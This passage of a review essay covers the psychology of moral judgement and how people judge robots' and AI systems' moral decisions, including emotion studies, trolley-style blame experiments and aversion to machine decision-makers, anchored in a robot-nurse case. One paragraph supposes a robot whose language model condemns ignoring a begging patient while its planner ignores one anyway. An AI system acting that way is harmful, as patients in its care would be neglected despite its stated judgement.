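It is also odd that studies of this kind usually count a utilitarian answer as a sign of poor moral judgement, since many moral philosophers would push the man. Two people can also give the same answer for very different reasons, one because she wants to save the five and the other because he doesn't mind harming someone. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, used a method that tries to distinguish these reasons by measuring sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for doing nothing.

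Clearer evidence suggests that people with psychopathy care less about harm. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how far they supported five kinds of moral concern. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to authority, loyalty or purity. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy affected judgements about causing other people distress. It argues that the usual dilemmas miss this effect because they test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning in words.

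So people with psychopathy seem to know most of what others know about right and wrong, while some of them give less weight to suffering. That would fit Malle's view fairly well if they really lacked empathy, but a 2025 review by Larsen, McLaren, Griffiths and Jalava casts doubt on that too. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* (2025), the review examined 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with the Hare checklist. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89% were not statistically significant, and the studies best able to detect a difference were slightly more likely than the weaker ones to find none.

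Larsen and colleagues counted significant results, a crude method, because the studies reported their data too poorly to combine. Many of the tests were also questionnaires, in which a manipulative person can claim to be kind, or asked people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, which doesn't measure whether they are moved by it. Still, if the review is right, psychopathy was never a good test of judgement without feeling. Rationalists then couldn't cite it as evidence that judgement survives a loss of empathy, nor could sentimentalists cite Blair's result as evidence against that view.

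### What happens after brain damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, gives a more direct test because it reduces emotional responses in people who previously had them. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007, *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*) found that six patients with this damage on both sides of the brain were unusually willing to endorse actions such as pushing the man off the footbridge.

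*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of these patients, reports that they usually answer moral questions as other people do, for example about cheating on taxes. But when a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands, they choose the utilitarian option more often and faster than other people.

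Measurements of skin sweat, which increases with emotional arousal, suggest why. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes work by Moretto and colleagues in which healthy people who reacted more strongly to a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm. The patients showed no such reaction before endorsing it. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports a similar tendency to endorse harm in people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, and notes that some patients with dementia affecting the frontal lobes show it too.

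Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage approved of the utilitarian option less often than other people, and skin measurements showed that they were more aroused. Together, these studies are much better evidence than the disgust experiments that emotion influences some moral judgements.

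Studies of patients with prefrontal damage are not good evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, because the patients still made judgements and in most cases reached the usual verdict. At most, people need a normal emotional response to reach the usual verdict on a narrow class of dilemmas, and philosophers disagree about whether that verdict is correct.

It is unclear whether blunted emotion explains the patients' answers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, as though they were angrier. A patient who had lost all emotion might instead be expected to accept any offer. The paper concludes that a simple explanation in terms of altered emotion won't work.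 Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, also say that the region's exact function remains unclear.

The review of brain damage reports that these patients tend to judge by outcomes and neglect intentions, so they would have trouble telling the two versions of Sharon's story apart. If they neglect intentions because they feel less, emotion may help people follow Malle's path to blame. But the review suggests that they have difficulty with anything beyond their present experience, including what is in somebody else's mind. A robot could track intentions without feeling anything if it had some other way of finding them out.

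### What Malle's conclusion amounts to

Malle claims only that we lack good evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. People often feel bad when they notice a norm violation, but he says it is unclear what that feeling does. It might mark the event as important, motivate people to look for the cause, or bias them towards blaming somebody. Malle and Scheutz conclude that a machine's lack of emotional responses will hardly matter in practice if its judgements are about as sensitive as ours to severity, cause and intention.

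That caution was justified, and the failed disgust experiments have since strengthened the case for it. But failing to show that emotion is necessary doesn't show that it is unnecessary. Malle supports his claim that people can make moral judgements without much affect by citing a brain-imaging study of criminals with psychopathy. If these people have more normal feelings than was assumed, the study is weaker support than it seemed in 2015.

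No experiment of this kind could refute Prinz. If someone with no disposition to anger or guilt passed every test, he could say that the person had learned to predict moral judgements without making any. That is a claim about what deserves the name, and a hospital need not settle it before deciding whether a robot's verdicts are any use. Malle's approach avoids the issue, because he asks which capacities people expect of one another. (They may well expect feeling, but then it is a condition for their trust and not for a correct verdict.)

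Whether people need emotion to learn right from wrong is a harder problem for him. Patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood had already spent decades learning this with their emotions intact. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, whereas people with similar damage from adulthood usually keep that knowledge. Two cases prove little, and the damage could have disrupted learning in ways unrelated to emotion, but the findings are what one would expect if emotion helps children acquire moral judgement.

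### From people to robots

Even if people with psychopathy judge well and feel little, they grew up among people who feel. Their parents shouted when they hit someone, other children cried, and teachers treated cruelty more seriously than chatter. They could have learned from these reactions to tell moral wrongs from minor rule-breaking. Their success would show that one person can judge well without moral emotions in a community that has them, but not whether anyone would have made that distinction if nobody had ever felt anything.

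A robot nurse would not have to invent morality on its own either. In Malle's account of how children learn norms, an adult's strong reaction shows the child that a violation matters and leaves a stronger memory. A robot could record the reaction and give the norm a higher priority without sharing the adult's anger.

However, a robot that had learned from people's reactions which acts are cruel might do as well as anyone on familiar cases and then fail on a new one, where nobody had reacted yet. A driver who cannot tell red from green has a similar problem. He can obey most traffic lights because other people have told him that red is at the top, but this doesn't help him when the lights are mounted sideways. In a new case, a nurse who has feelings might notice that something was wrong simply because the patient's distress upset her.

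The other difficulty is that a correct judgement may not lead to action. Marshall and colleagues describe a study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser in which offenders with psychopathy answered dilemmas much as other people did. Cima and colleagues argued that such people know right from wrong but don't care enough to act accordingly. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* distinguishes what people judge to be right from what they say they would do, and found a difference only in what they say they would do. Both studies used imaginary cases, so they don't show what the participants would really have done.

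In people, concern for others usually turns moral judgement into action, as Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser suggest. A designer could connect judgement to action in a robot by other means. If the robot judges that leaving a patient in pain is wrong, its planning system can give high priority to getting help. Malle and Scheutz in effect proposed this.

However, a robot with good moral judgement would not necessarily act on it, because somebody has to build and test the connection between judgement and action. A robot might use a language model to judge situations and a separate system to plan its movements. It could then correctly say that nobody should ignore a patient who is begging for help, yet ignore one itself while delivering towels. Tests that check only the model's verdicts would not find this fault.

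### Learning from people who feel

Language models complicate this debate, most of which took place before they could give moral verdicts. A model learns from an enormous amount of text by people who were angry, ashamed, sympathetic or disgusted when they wrote it, so emotion influences its judgements whether or not it can feel anything itself.

This makes a successful language model poor evidence for rationalism. If a model judged the theft of the morphine exactly as a good nurse would, a rationalist could say that it had done so without feeling. But a sentimentalist could reply that it had learned from the verdicts of people who did feel, much as the colour-blind driver learned about red from people who could see it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model on text written by people without moral emotions, and no such collection exists.

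Designers can't assume that a calm machine will be fair, because a model may inherit people's anger from their writing. Malle hopes that a robot could criticise people without the anger that makes them defensive, but it is easier to keep anger out of a robot's tone than out of its judgements. If people write more harshly about theft by an addict than about the same theft by a surgeon, a model may learn to judge the addict more harshly, and then explain its judgement calmly. A hospital could check for this by giving the model accounts of a morphine theft that differ only in who the thief is.

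People also write more about what upsets them. A dramatic act of cruelty leads to newspaper reports and furious comments, while a patient in pain who doesn't complain may get one line in a chart. A model could therefore learn a lot about cruelty and still overlook that patient. Words like "cruel" and "stole" convey a writer's reaction to an event, and some models may have done badly on Kilov's second set of stories partly because such words were missing. A robot on a ward would usually have to judge situations without them.

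## Do people hold robots to the same moral standards as humans?

People will judge robots too, and may hold them to different standards than they hold each other. If a human nurse and a robot nurse each left a patient in pain while waiting for the doctor, the family might forgive only one of them. Malle and his colleagues began testing whether people judge humans and robots differently in 2015, using a dilemma set in a mine.

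### A runaway train in a coal mine

In the story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail controls in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes. If nothing changes, the train will hit a wall and kill them. Switching it onto a side rail will save the four but kill one miner working there. Each participant read about only one agent and one decision, so nobody compared the human with the robot directly.

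The experiments had 316 participants in total. Sixty-five percent of people said it was permissible for the repairman to switch the train, and 78% said so about the robot. Participants also gave the repairman an average of 53.8 points of blame for switching the train and 18.2 for leaving it alone. The robot got an average of 40.6 for switching it and 31.8 for leaving it alone.

People blamed the robot about 13 points less than the repairman for sacrificing one miner, and about 14 points more for letting four die. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 follow-up, Malle and Scheutz describe this as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action. These averages only partly support that description, because the robot also got more blame for acting than for not acting. The difference was 8.8 points for the robot, compared with 35.6 for the repairman.

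### Permissible, wrong or blameworthy?

The participants also said whether the decision was morally wrong. People can answer the three questions differently without contradicting themselves, so the questions don't necessarily measure a single standard.

When people judge whether an act is permissible, they are judging what the norm allows, and they can do this before anyone has decided anything. They are also judging only one option, so they can think the robot may switch the train without thinking that it must. Judgments of wrongness are about the act the agent chose. Blame also depends on the agent's reasons and abilities, as in Malle's path model, so blaming a robot and a human unequally doesn't show that people apply different norms to them.

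Some of the answers have also held up better than others. In the 2015 experiments, judgements of wrongness showed the same kind of asymmetry as blame, but Malle and Scheutz report that later studies in Malle's laboratory usually found a weak asymmetry or none. The permissibility result is also uncertain. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the data from the first 2015 experiment and got 73.5% for the robot and 65.4% for the human. With 127 participants, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

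Even the average blame ratings can mislead, because some people refuse to blame a machine at all and give it a rating of zero. If a third of participants did this and the others gave the robot 45 points, its average would be 30. The robot would seem to receive less blame than a human with an average of 40, although everyone willing to judge it had given it more. Malle's group therefore usually repeats its analysis without the people who refuse.

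### Does it matter what the robot looks like?

Readers of the original story had to imagine what the robot looked like. For the 2016 study, an artist drew four versions of the agent: a stationary AI, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and a human repairman. The text was the same for both robots.

In the first experiment, with 633 participants, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for leaving the train alone than for switching it. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for switching it, and they also blamed the repairman more for switching it. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, but only if the robot looks mechanical.

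The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment with 941 participants, which they reported in full, did not replicate the result. People blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for not acting. The pattern returned in a third experiment with 423 participants, but the difference between the mechanical robot and the human was again not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The asymmetry also disappeared when the story said that the agent might "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto a side rail.

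It is also odd that people judged the stationary AI much as they judged the human, although it looked nothing like one. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no clear picture of an AI and fall back on what would be right or wrong for anybody. If so, looking human cannot be the only thing that makes people apply human standards to a machine.

Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland found a different effect of appearance. They showed people several dilemmas of this kind beside a picture of a man or one of three robots. The robots were Honda's Asimo, which is humanoid but obviously a machine; Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*; and Sonny with a human face blended in. 150 people in a public library and 398 people online used a seven-point scale to rate how moral the agent's decisions were. They rated the same decisions as less moral when either of the two more human-looking robots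 made them than when the man or Asimo did.

The researchers connect this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something that looks almost human. Their results are compatible with those of Malle and Scheutz, whose humanoid robot was a simple cartoon that nobody would mistake for a person. People might judge a robot nurse with a head and arms much like a human nurse, but judge one with realistic skin more harshly whatever it did. Laakasuo's larger experiment gave no sign that people wanted robots to be more utilitarian than humans. Participants preferred rule-based decisions, and this preference didn't depend reliably on who was deciding.

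In the first picture experiment using the mine dilemma, people blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but they also rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy when he switched it. So a robot designed to make the choice that attracts less blame could lose some trust.

### A missile strike and the chain of command

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017; also published as a book chapter in 2019) moved the problem to a war. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI has to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching risks a child's life, and cancelling risks a terrorist attack.

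Among the people willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80% said that the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human or a machine. But they blamed the human and the machines differently, and the difference depended on what the agent decided. In explaining their judgements, they referred to the chain of command, and they were less ready to see a machine as part of it. A pilot who follows an approved plan can say that he was carrying out orders, but people don't seem to think of a drone with the same orders as a subordinate.

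This study makes the best case for asking separately about what an agent should do and how much blame it deserves. Malle and colleagues found that people held humans and machines to the same standard on the first question but to different standards on the second, so asking only one would have led to a misleading conclusion.

### Replications in the United States and Japan

Komatsu and colleagues describe a series of studies by Scheutz and Malle with more than 3,000 American participants. The difference in blame between humans and robots averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small, and it appeared only when the agent did not intervene. The 2015 result therefore seems to be only partly right. People blame a robot more than a human for letting four miners die, but they do not reliably blame it less for killing the fifth.

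An earlier study by Komatsu in Japan had not found the American pattern, though its methods differed. Using a carefully translated story with 503 Japanese participants, Komatsu and colleagues did find the pattern, though somewhat weakly. They then ran a second experiment in both countries and analyzed responses from 712 Japanese and 422 American participants. In this story, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, which drops a worker onto the tracks and kills him.

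The table gives the average blame in several of these studies. It leaves out the failed experiment of 2016.

| Study | Human acts | Robot acts | Human does not act | Robot does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015, US | 53.8 | 40.6 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot, US | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, mechanical robot, US | 49.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
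| Komatsu and colleagues, first experiment, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second experiment, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In every row, the robot gets more blame than the human for doing nothing. In the early studies, it also gets less blame than the human for acting, but that difference almost disappears in the two most recent ones.

The effect in the last experiment was clearer among the Japanese participants than among the Americans, whose results were not statistically significant on their own. But when Komatsu and colleagues looked only at people who had said opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it shut, the robot got almost 17 points more blame than the human in both countries.

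Norms were less consistent. American participants were about as likely to permit the human to open the chute (56.8%) as the robot (54.8%). In Japan, 39.7% permitted the human to do it and 50.6% the robot. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes it less acceptable for a human to sacrifice someone but would hardly apply to a robot. But their first experiment had not shown the expected contrast between the two countries, so the explanation needs more testing.

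### Results from other dilemmas

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude from their own research that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents. This may be true only of some dilemmas. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023) reports similar norms for humans and robots when the agent only has to divert a train. In the footbridge dilemma, where the agent has to push a man to his death, more people thought a robot should do it than thought a human should.

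Other researchers have found the opposite difference. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues found that people considered it less permissible and more blameworthy for an AI than for a human to divert the train. But people did not rate the AI's choices as more or less moral, or more or less wrong, than the human's.

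A Finnish project tested whether people want robots to save the greater number when doing nothing is not an option. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which an agent must choose whom to rescue after an accident. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. The 2015 experiments alone might have led a designer to build a robot that saved the two.

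### Why might people judge robots differently?

Americans mostly seem to apply the same norm to robots and humans when a train has to be diverted or a missile launched. They still blame the two differently, and different norms can't explain that. People may nevertheless have different norms for robots in some cases, and the footbridge result and the Japanese answers about the chute give this some support. If so, a designer who wanted to satisfy those norms would have to make a robot more willing than a person to harm one individual for the sake of several others.

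People may make different assumptions about the minds of robots and humans. We can easily imagine a repairman who knows that killing one colleague would save more lives but cannot bring himself to do it, and most of us would sympathise with him. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to imagine what goes on in a robot that does nothing, and therefore harder to justify its decision. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot may seem more rational than a person and less troubled by guilt.

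This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Psychologists often measure how far people think something can think and plan (perceived agency) and how far they think it can feel (perceived experience). In the third picture experiment, the drawings did not change people's ratings of robots on either measure. However, the questions were about robots in general, so participants may have thought differently about the robot in the drawing. Japanese participants thought robots had more of both capacities than Americans did, but their extra blame for an inactive robot followed the same pattern as the Americans'.

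The missile study suggests that the difference in blame comes from the justifications people think an agent has. People could hold a pilot and a drone to the same norm but blame them differently if they think only the pilot can appeal to orders. This overlaps with the explanation about minds, because only someone who can feel horror can be excused for being too horrified to act. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by telling participants that a commander had given the human and the machine the same order and that both had to obey it. If the difference in blame disappeared, this would suggest that people had assumed only the human could appeal to orders. If it remained, their beliefs about the agents' minds would be a more likely cause.

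It would be a mistake to make a robot more likely to sacrifice people just because observers blame it more than a human for doing nothing. As far as these studies show, many of the observers who blame the robot would tell it and a human to do the same thing.

### What a story about a mine leaves out

The experiments don't tell us whether the family would blame a robot nurse more than a human nurse for withholding morphine. They might, because the robot nurse, like the repairman who didn't act, would have done nothing. But the repairman had no instructions about the train, whereas the nurse's rule is to wait for the doctor's approval. People might excuse the robot for following that rule or, if they treat it like the drone, they might not accept the doctor's authority as an excuse.

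The stories also specify the outcome of each option. A real nurse doesn't know whether another dose will stop the patient's breathing, and she can check again in ten minutes or try another doctor. Much of what people blame each other for at work is carelessness or bad luck, which these dilemmas leave out. In experiments that included accidents, people judged machines more harshly than humans. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* attributes this to people judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People might therefore be less forgiving of a robot than of a nurse who gave the wrong dose through the same honest mistake. A language model might not judge such a case neutrally either, since *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars.

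Small changes in wording also affect how people judge robots. In the story about the mine, the robot "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, words that describe it as having a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on such descriptions. People who read them held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed them and clarified the question about responsibility, people gave both robots and humans more credit for good consequences than blame for bad ones. On a ward, people would have no such description and would have to decide for themselves whether the robot had recognised anything.

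The participants had also only read a few paragraphs about the robot. A patient would have seen it bring her medicine every day for a week, and the staff would know whether it usually called for help too early or too late. Malle and Scheutz point out that researchers can't stage life-and-death decisions, so they have to rely on stories for those. Researchers could still study smaller decisions in person. Laakasuo and colleagues used stories closer to nursing and found that people dislike robots that violate a patient's autonomy but like robots that disobey orders. These findings offer little guidance for cases where a patient begs for something the rules forbid.

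Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, in *When I Choose for You*, took a step towards testing people face to face. They sat 20 Italian speakers, one at a time, beside a research assistant who asked, "What should I do?" after each of 42 dilemmas. In one, a dying patient asks whether he is getting better, and the participant must choose between the truth and a comforting lie. The assistant was human, but the researchers plan to repeat the experiment with a robot.

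## Why do people distrust moral decisions made by machines?

A patient's family could agree with everything a robot nurse did about the morphine and still object to a robot making the decision. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested how common this objection is. Participants in its nine studies mostly judged whether a machine should be making such decisions, whereas those in Malle's experiments with the mine judged what a robot had done.

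### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In the first study, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read that driving can involve life-and-death decisions. Some read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and others that a computer program would. They then rated whether the driver or program should decide, whether doing so was appropriate, and whether somebody should forbid it. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5. The human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

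The gap is large, but people have let human drivers make these decisions for more than a century. Participants also did not know how well the program drove, so they may just have expected it to crash more often.

In the second study, either a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives or a supercomputer called CompNet decided whether to release prisoners on parole. The committee scored 3.42 for permissibility and CompNet 1.80. Participants also rated both on the two dimensions of perceived mind, again from 1 to 5. For agency, which covered thinking, planning and foresight, they gave CompNet 2.73 and the committee 3.88. For experience, which covered compassion, empathy and guilt as well as pain and fear, they gave CompNet 1.20 and the committee 3.70. So participants thought the computer could think to some extent but feel almost nothing.

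The next two studies described decisions that ended badly. In one, a car has hit a child, who faces permanent paralysis unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him. As in the morphine case, there is no time to wait, and nobody can reach the usual decision-makers, here his parents. A doctor or a computer system called HealthComp chooses to operate, and the child dies. The doctor scored 2.81 and HealthComp 1.91. In the other study, a colonel or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb, misses him and kills four children. The colonel scored 2.97 and CompNet 1.69.

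Both stories steered readers by describing the machine as very good at rational thinking but "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the doctor and the colonel had a great capacity for both. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone study with 243 new people, without these descriptions. The colonel scored 2.77 and CompNet 1.65, a gap of 1.12 points instead of 1.28. People also rated CompNet's capacity to feel at 1.08, close to the lowest possible score, so the phrase about compassion had mostly matched what they already believed.

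### When the machine decides well

To test whether people object to machines only because they expect them to decide badly, Bigman and Gray gave the stories better endings. In the fifth study, half of the participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. This ending raised the average permissibility score from 2.37 to 3.08, but it did not reliably change the human's advantage over the machine. Across both endings, the colonel scored 3.53 and CompNet 1.90.

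In the sixth study, Jason survives the operation and regains control of his body, and the story contains no mention of anyone's compassion. The doctor scored 3.43 and HealthComp 2.71. This gap was the smallest in the first six studies, but still clear.

HealthComp in this story comes close to the cold but correct judge that Malle had in mind. Its decision saved a child from paralysis, but people still found it less acceptable than the same decision by a doctor. However, a good outcome does not prove that a decision was good, and some participants may have thought that HealthComp was just lucky.

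### How much does a missing mind explain?

Bigman and Gray argue that people object to machines partly because machines seem to lack a full human mind. They support this with mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the difference between two groups into parts associated with other measurements. For agency, the calculation is:

part of the gap linked to agency = difference in perceived agency × change in permissibility per point of agency

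In the parole study, people rated CompNet 1.15 points lower than the committee for agency. Among people who read about the same decision-maker and gave it the same rating for experience, each extra point of agency was associated with about 0.68 more points of permissibility. Multiplying these gives 0.78, or about half of the 1.62-point gap in permissibility. The same calculation for experience gives 0.18, which leaves about 0.64 points that neither rating explains.

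The table converts Bigman and Gray's results for the other studies into the same units.

| Story | Says the machine lacks compassion? | Gap between human and machine | Part linked to agency | Part linked to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | No | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Surgery, child dies | Yes | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Drone, children die | Yes | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Drone, children die (repeat) | No | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
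| Drone, both endings | Yes | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Surgery, child recovers | No | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 (could be chance) |

In the surgery studies, the two parts add up to more than the whole gap. So once Bigman and Gray adjusted for people's ratings of mind, people slightly favored the machine over the doctor, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The table also suggests that the phrase about compassion mattered more than the repeated drone study implies. Experience accounted for more of the gap than agency did in all three studies that used the phrase, but in only one of the three that didn't. Experience explained least in the parole study, the only one in the table whose ratings of experience included compassion and empathy. The stories also differ in other ways, so this is only a hint. But telling people that a machine has no compassion may make them give more weight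 to feeling, even if they already assumed it had none.

A more basic problem is that mediation analysis can show that the measurements fit a causal explanation, but not that the explanation is true. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but they could not assign them opinions about its mind. People who already disliked the machine's decision might have been less willing to say that the machine could think. This is more likely in the surgery and drone studies, where participants rated permissibility before they rated minds. The fifth study provides some evidence of this effect. People attributed more mind to whoever fired the missile when they read that it had killed the terrorist than when they read that it had killed children, although nothing else about the colonel or CompNet had changed.

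Varying the decision-maker's mental capacities is more informative, and Bigman and Gray did this with a human character. They described Colonel Jones as having a high or low capacity for thought (agency) and for feeling (experience), and 485 people each read one of the four versions. Higher agency raised his permissibility score from 2.71 to 3.27, and higher experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24.

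This roughly compares someone who feels with someone who is cold, a comparison for which Malle cited no study, and the result is what he would have predicted. But the ability to think mattered about as much as the ability to feel. People may also find an unfeeling colonel disturbing because they expect humans, but not computers, to have feelings.

None of this shows that people object specifically to machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray did not test any non-moral decisions, and they acknowledge that people might dislike machines making those too.

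### Three attempts to make machines acceptable

Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion, using the story about Jason each time.

One attempt limited the machine to giving advice. When 100 people were asked who should decide about the operation, only four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp. So most people wanted the machine involved, as long as a person made the decision.

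Another attempt made the machine seem more capable of feeling. In this experiment, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp. In one version, it had an expressionless voice and said it had no emotions. In the other, it had an expressive voice and said it had emotions. The expressive version raised HealthComp's rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may have unnerved people, which would have cancelled out any benefit. People also may not have believed that HealthComp had emotions, since 1.95 is still a very low score.

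The last attempt gave the machine more expertise. In one version, 201 people chose either the doctor or HealthComp to decide whether to risk a child's life. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a success rate of 75%. But 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, even though nothing in the story suggested that the machine had feelings.

In the other version, each person read about only the doctor or only HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. HealthComp scored 2.49 on average and the doctor 2.94, and the success rate made no significant difference. An average doctor scored slightly higher than an expert machine (2.94 against 2.63), though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

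Bigman and Gray conclude that people accept an expert machine only when a direct comparison makes its advantage obvious. That is probably right, but everyone in the second version had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time, so they could have made the comparison themselves. It is also strange that expertise did not help the doctor. If people think a doctor who is right 95% of the time has no more right to decide than one who is right 75% of the time, the permissibility score may measure who is entitled to decide more than who would decide well. People could think that a machine has no right to decide and still choose it when a child's life is at risk.

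### Why people distrust those who do the sums

People may distrust machines for calculating as well as for lacking feeling, since they tend to be wary of anyone who approaches morality by calculation. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied how people see someone who would push the man off the footbridge to save five others. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, they report that across nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants, people trusted someone who gave this utilitarian answer less than someone who refused to kill. In a game where participants could entrust money to another person and hope to get it back, they entrusted more to people who had refused to sacrifice anyone.

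However, people who supported the sacrifice but said the decision was difficult earned as much trust as those who refused. This suggests that people object less to the answer than to someone reaching it without struggle. A robot that gives the utilitarian answer would have trouble earning the same trust, because few people would believe it if it said it had found the decision hard.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why refusing to kill earns trust, and these have different implications for a robot. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman points out that you can't rely on someone who judges everything by its consequences, because they might decide to break a rule when dealing with you. David Pizarro emphasises respect instead. According to Newswise, he said that people like those who follow moral rules like this one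 because the rules tend to protect the wishes of others, not because people like sticklers. One of the experiments supports him, as people trusted someone who respected the wishes of those involved, even when this meant breaking a moral rule, more than someone who always followed the rules.

If Pizarro is right, the robot nurse could lose the patient's trust by following the rule about approval too rigidly. The patient is begging for morphine, so the nurse would have to break that rule to respect her wishes. The footbridge case has no such conflict, because the man doesn't want to be pushed and the rule against killing also forbids pushing him.

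Other researchers have confirmed the basic finding, but it does not hold everywhere. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) argues that people do not always prefer the rule-follower. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, describe a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Political leaders lost trust if they supported harming some people for the greater good, but gained it if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would help most. People may want a leader to be impartial in a way they would dislike in a friend. Nobody has established whether a robot nurse is more like a leader or a friend.

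### Human and artificial advisers

Myers and Everett tested whether distrust of utilitarians explains distrust of machines. Their four studies, with 2,604 British participants in total, were about advisers, so a person always made the final decision.

In the first study, 1,008 people read two dilemmas, each with advice from a different adviser. The advisers were either both human or both AI systems. In one dilemma, a man hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with only one. One adviser was utilitarian and appealed to the greater good, while the other said that killing people is just wrong. Human and AI advisers used the same wording.

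Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less in dilemmas like the crying baby, where the death is the means of saving the others, and more in dilemmas like the hospital, where it is a side effect. This fits Malle's finding that people thought the repairman more trustworthy when he switched the train.

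Agreement explains some of this, because people trust advisers who share their opinions. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, compared with 42% when it was the means. But when Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, people still trusted the rule-based advisers slightly more in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which nobody dies. In one, an engineer must choose between a week of building houses for charity and a week with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. People again trusted AI advisers less than humans, and utilitarian advisers less than others. After the researchers controlled for agreement, advisers who recommended the charity no longer lost trust, but those who recommended killing still did. This loss of trust was larger for human advisers than for AI advisers. Rule-based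 advice surprised people more than utilitarian advice when it came from an AI, and less when it came from a human.

In the last two studies, participants compared several advisers and guessed which was an AI. The final one had 377 participants and used a story in which a gunman tells an employee, James, to kill one colleague or let a bomb kill five others. In one variation, the bomb would kill about 1,000 people. In another, James became Julie, which should make no moral difference. There were four advisers:

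- One always recommended killing the colleague.
- One never did.
- One recommended it only when 1,000 lives were at risk.
- One recommended it only when the employee was a woman.

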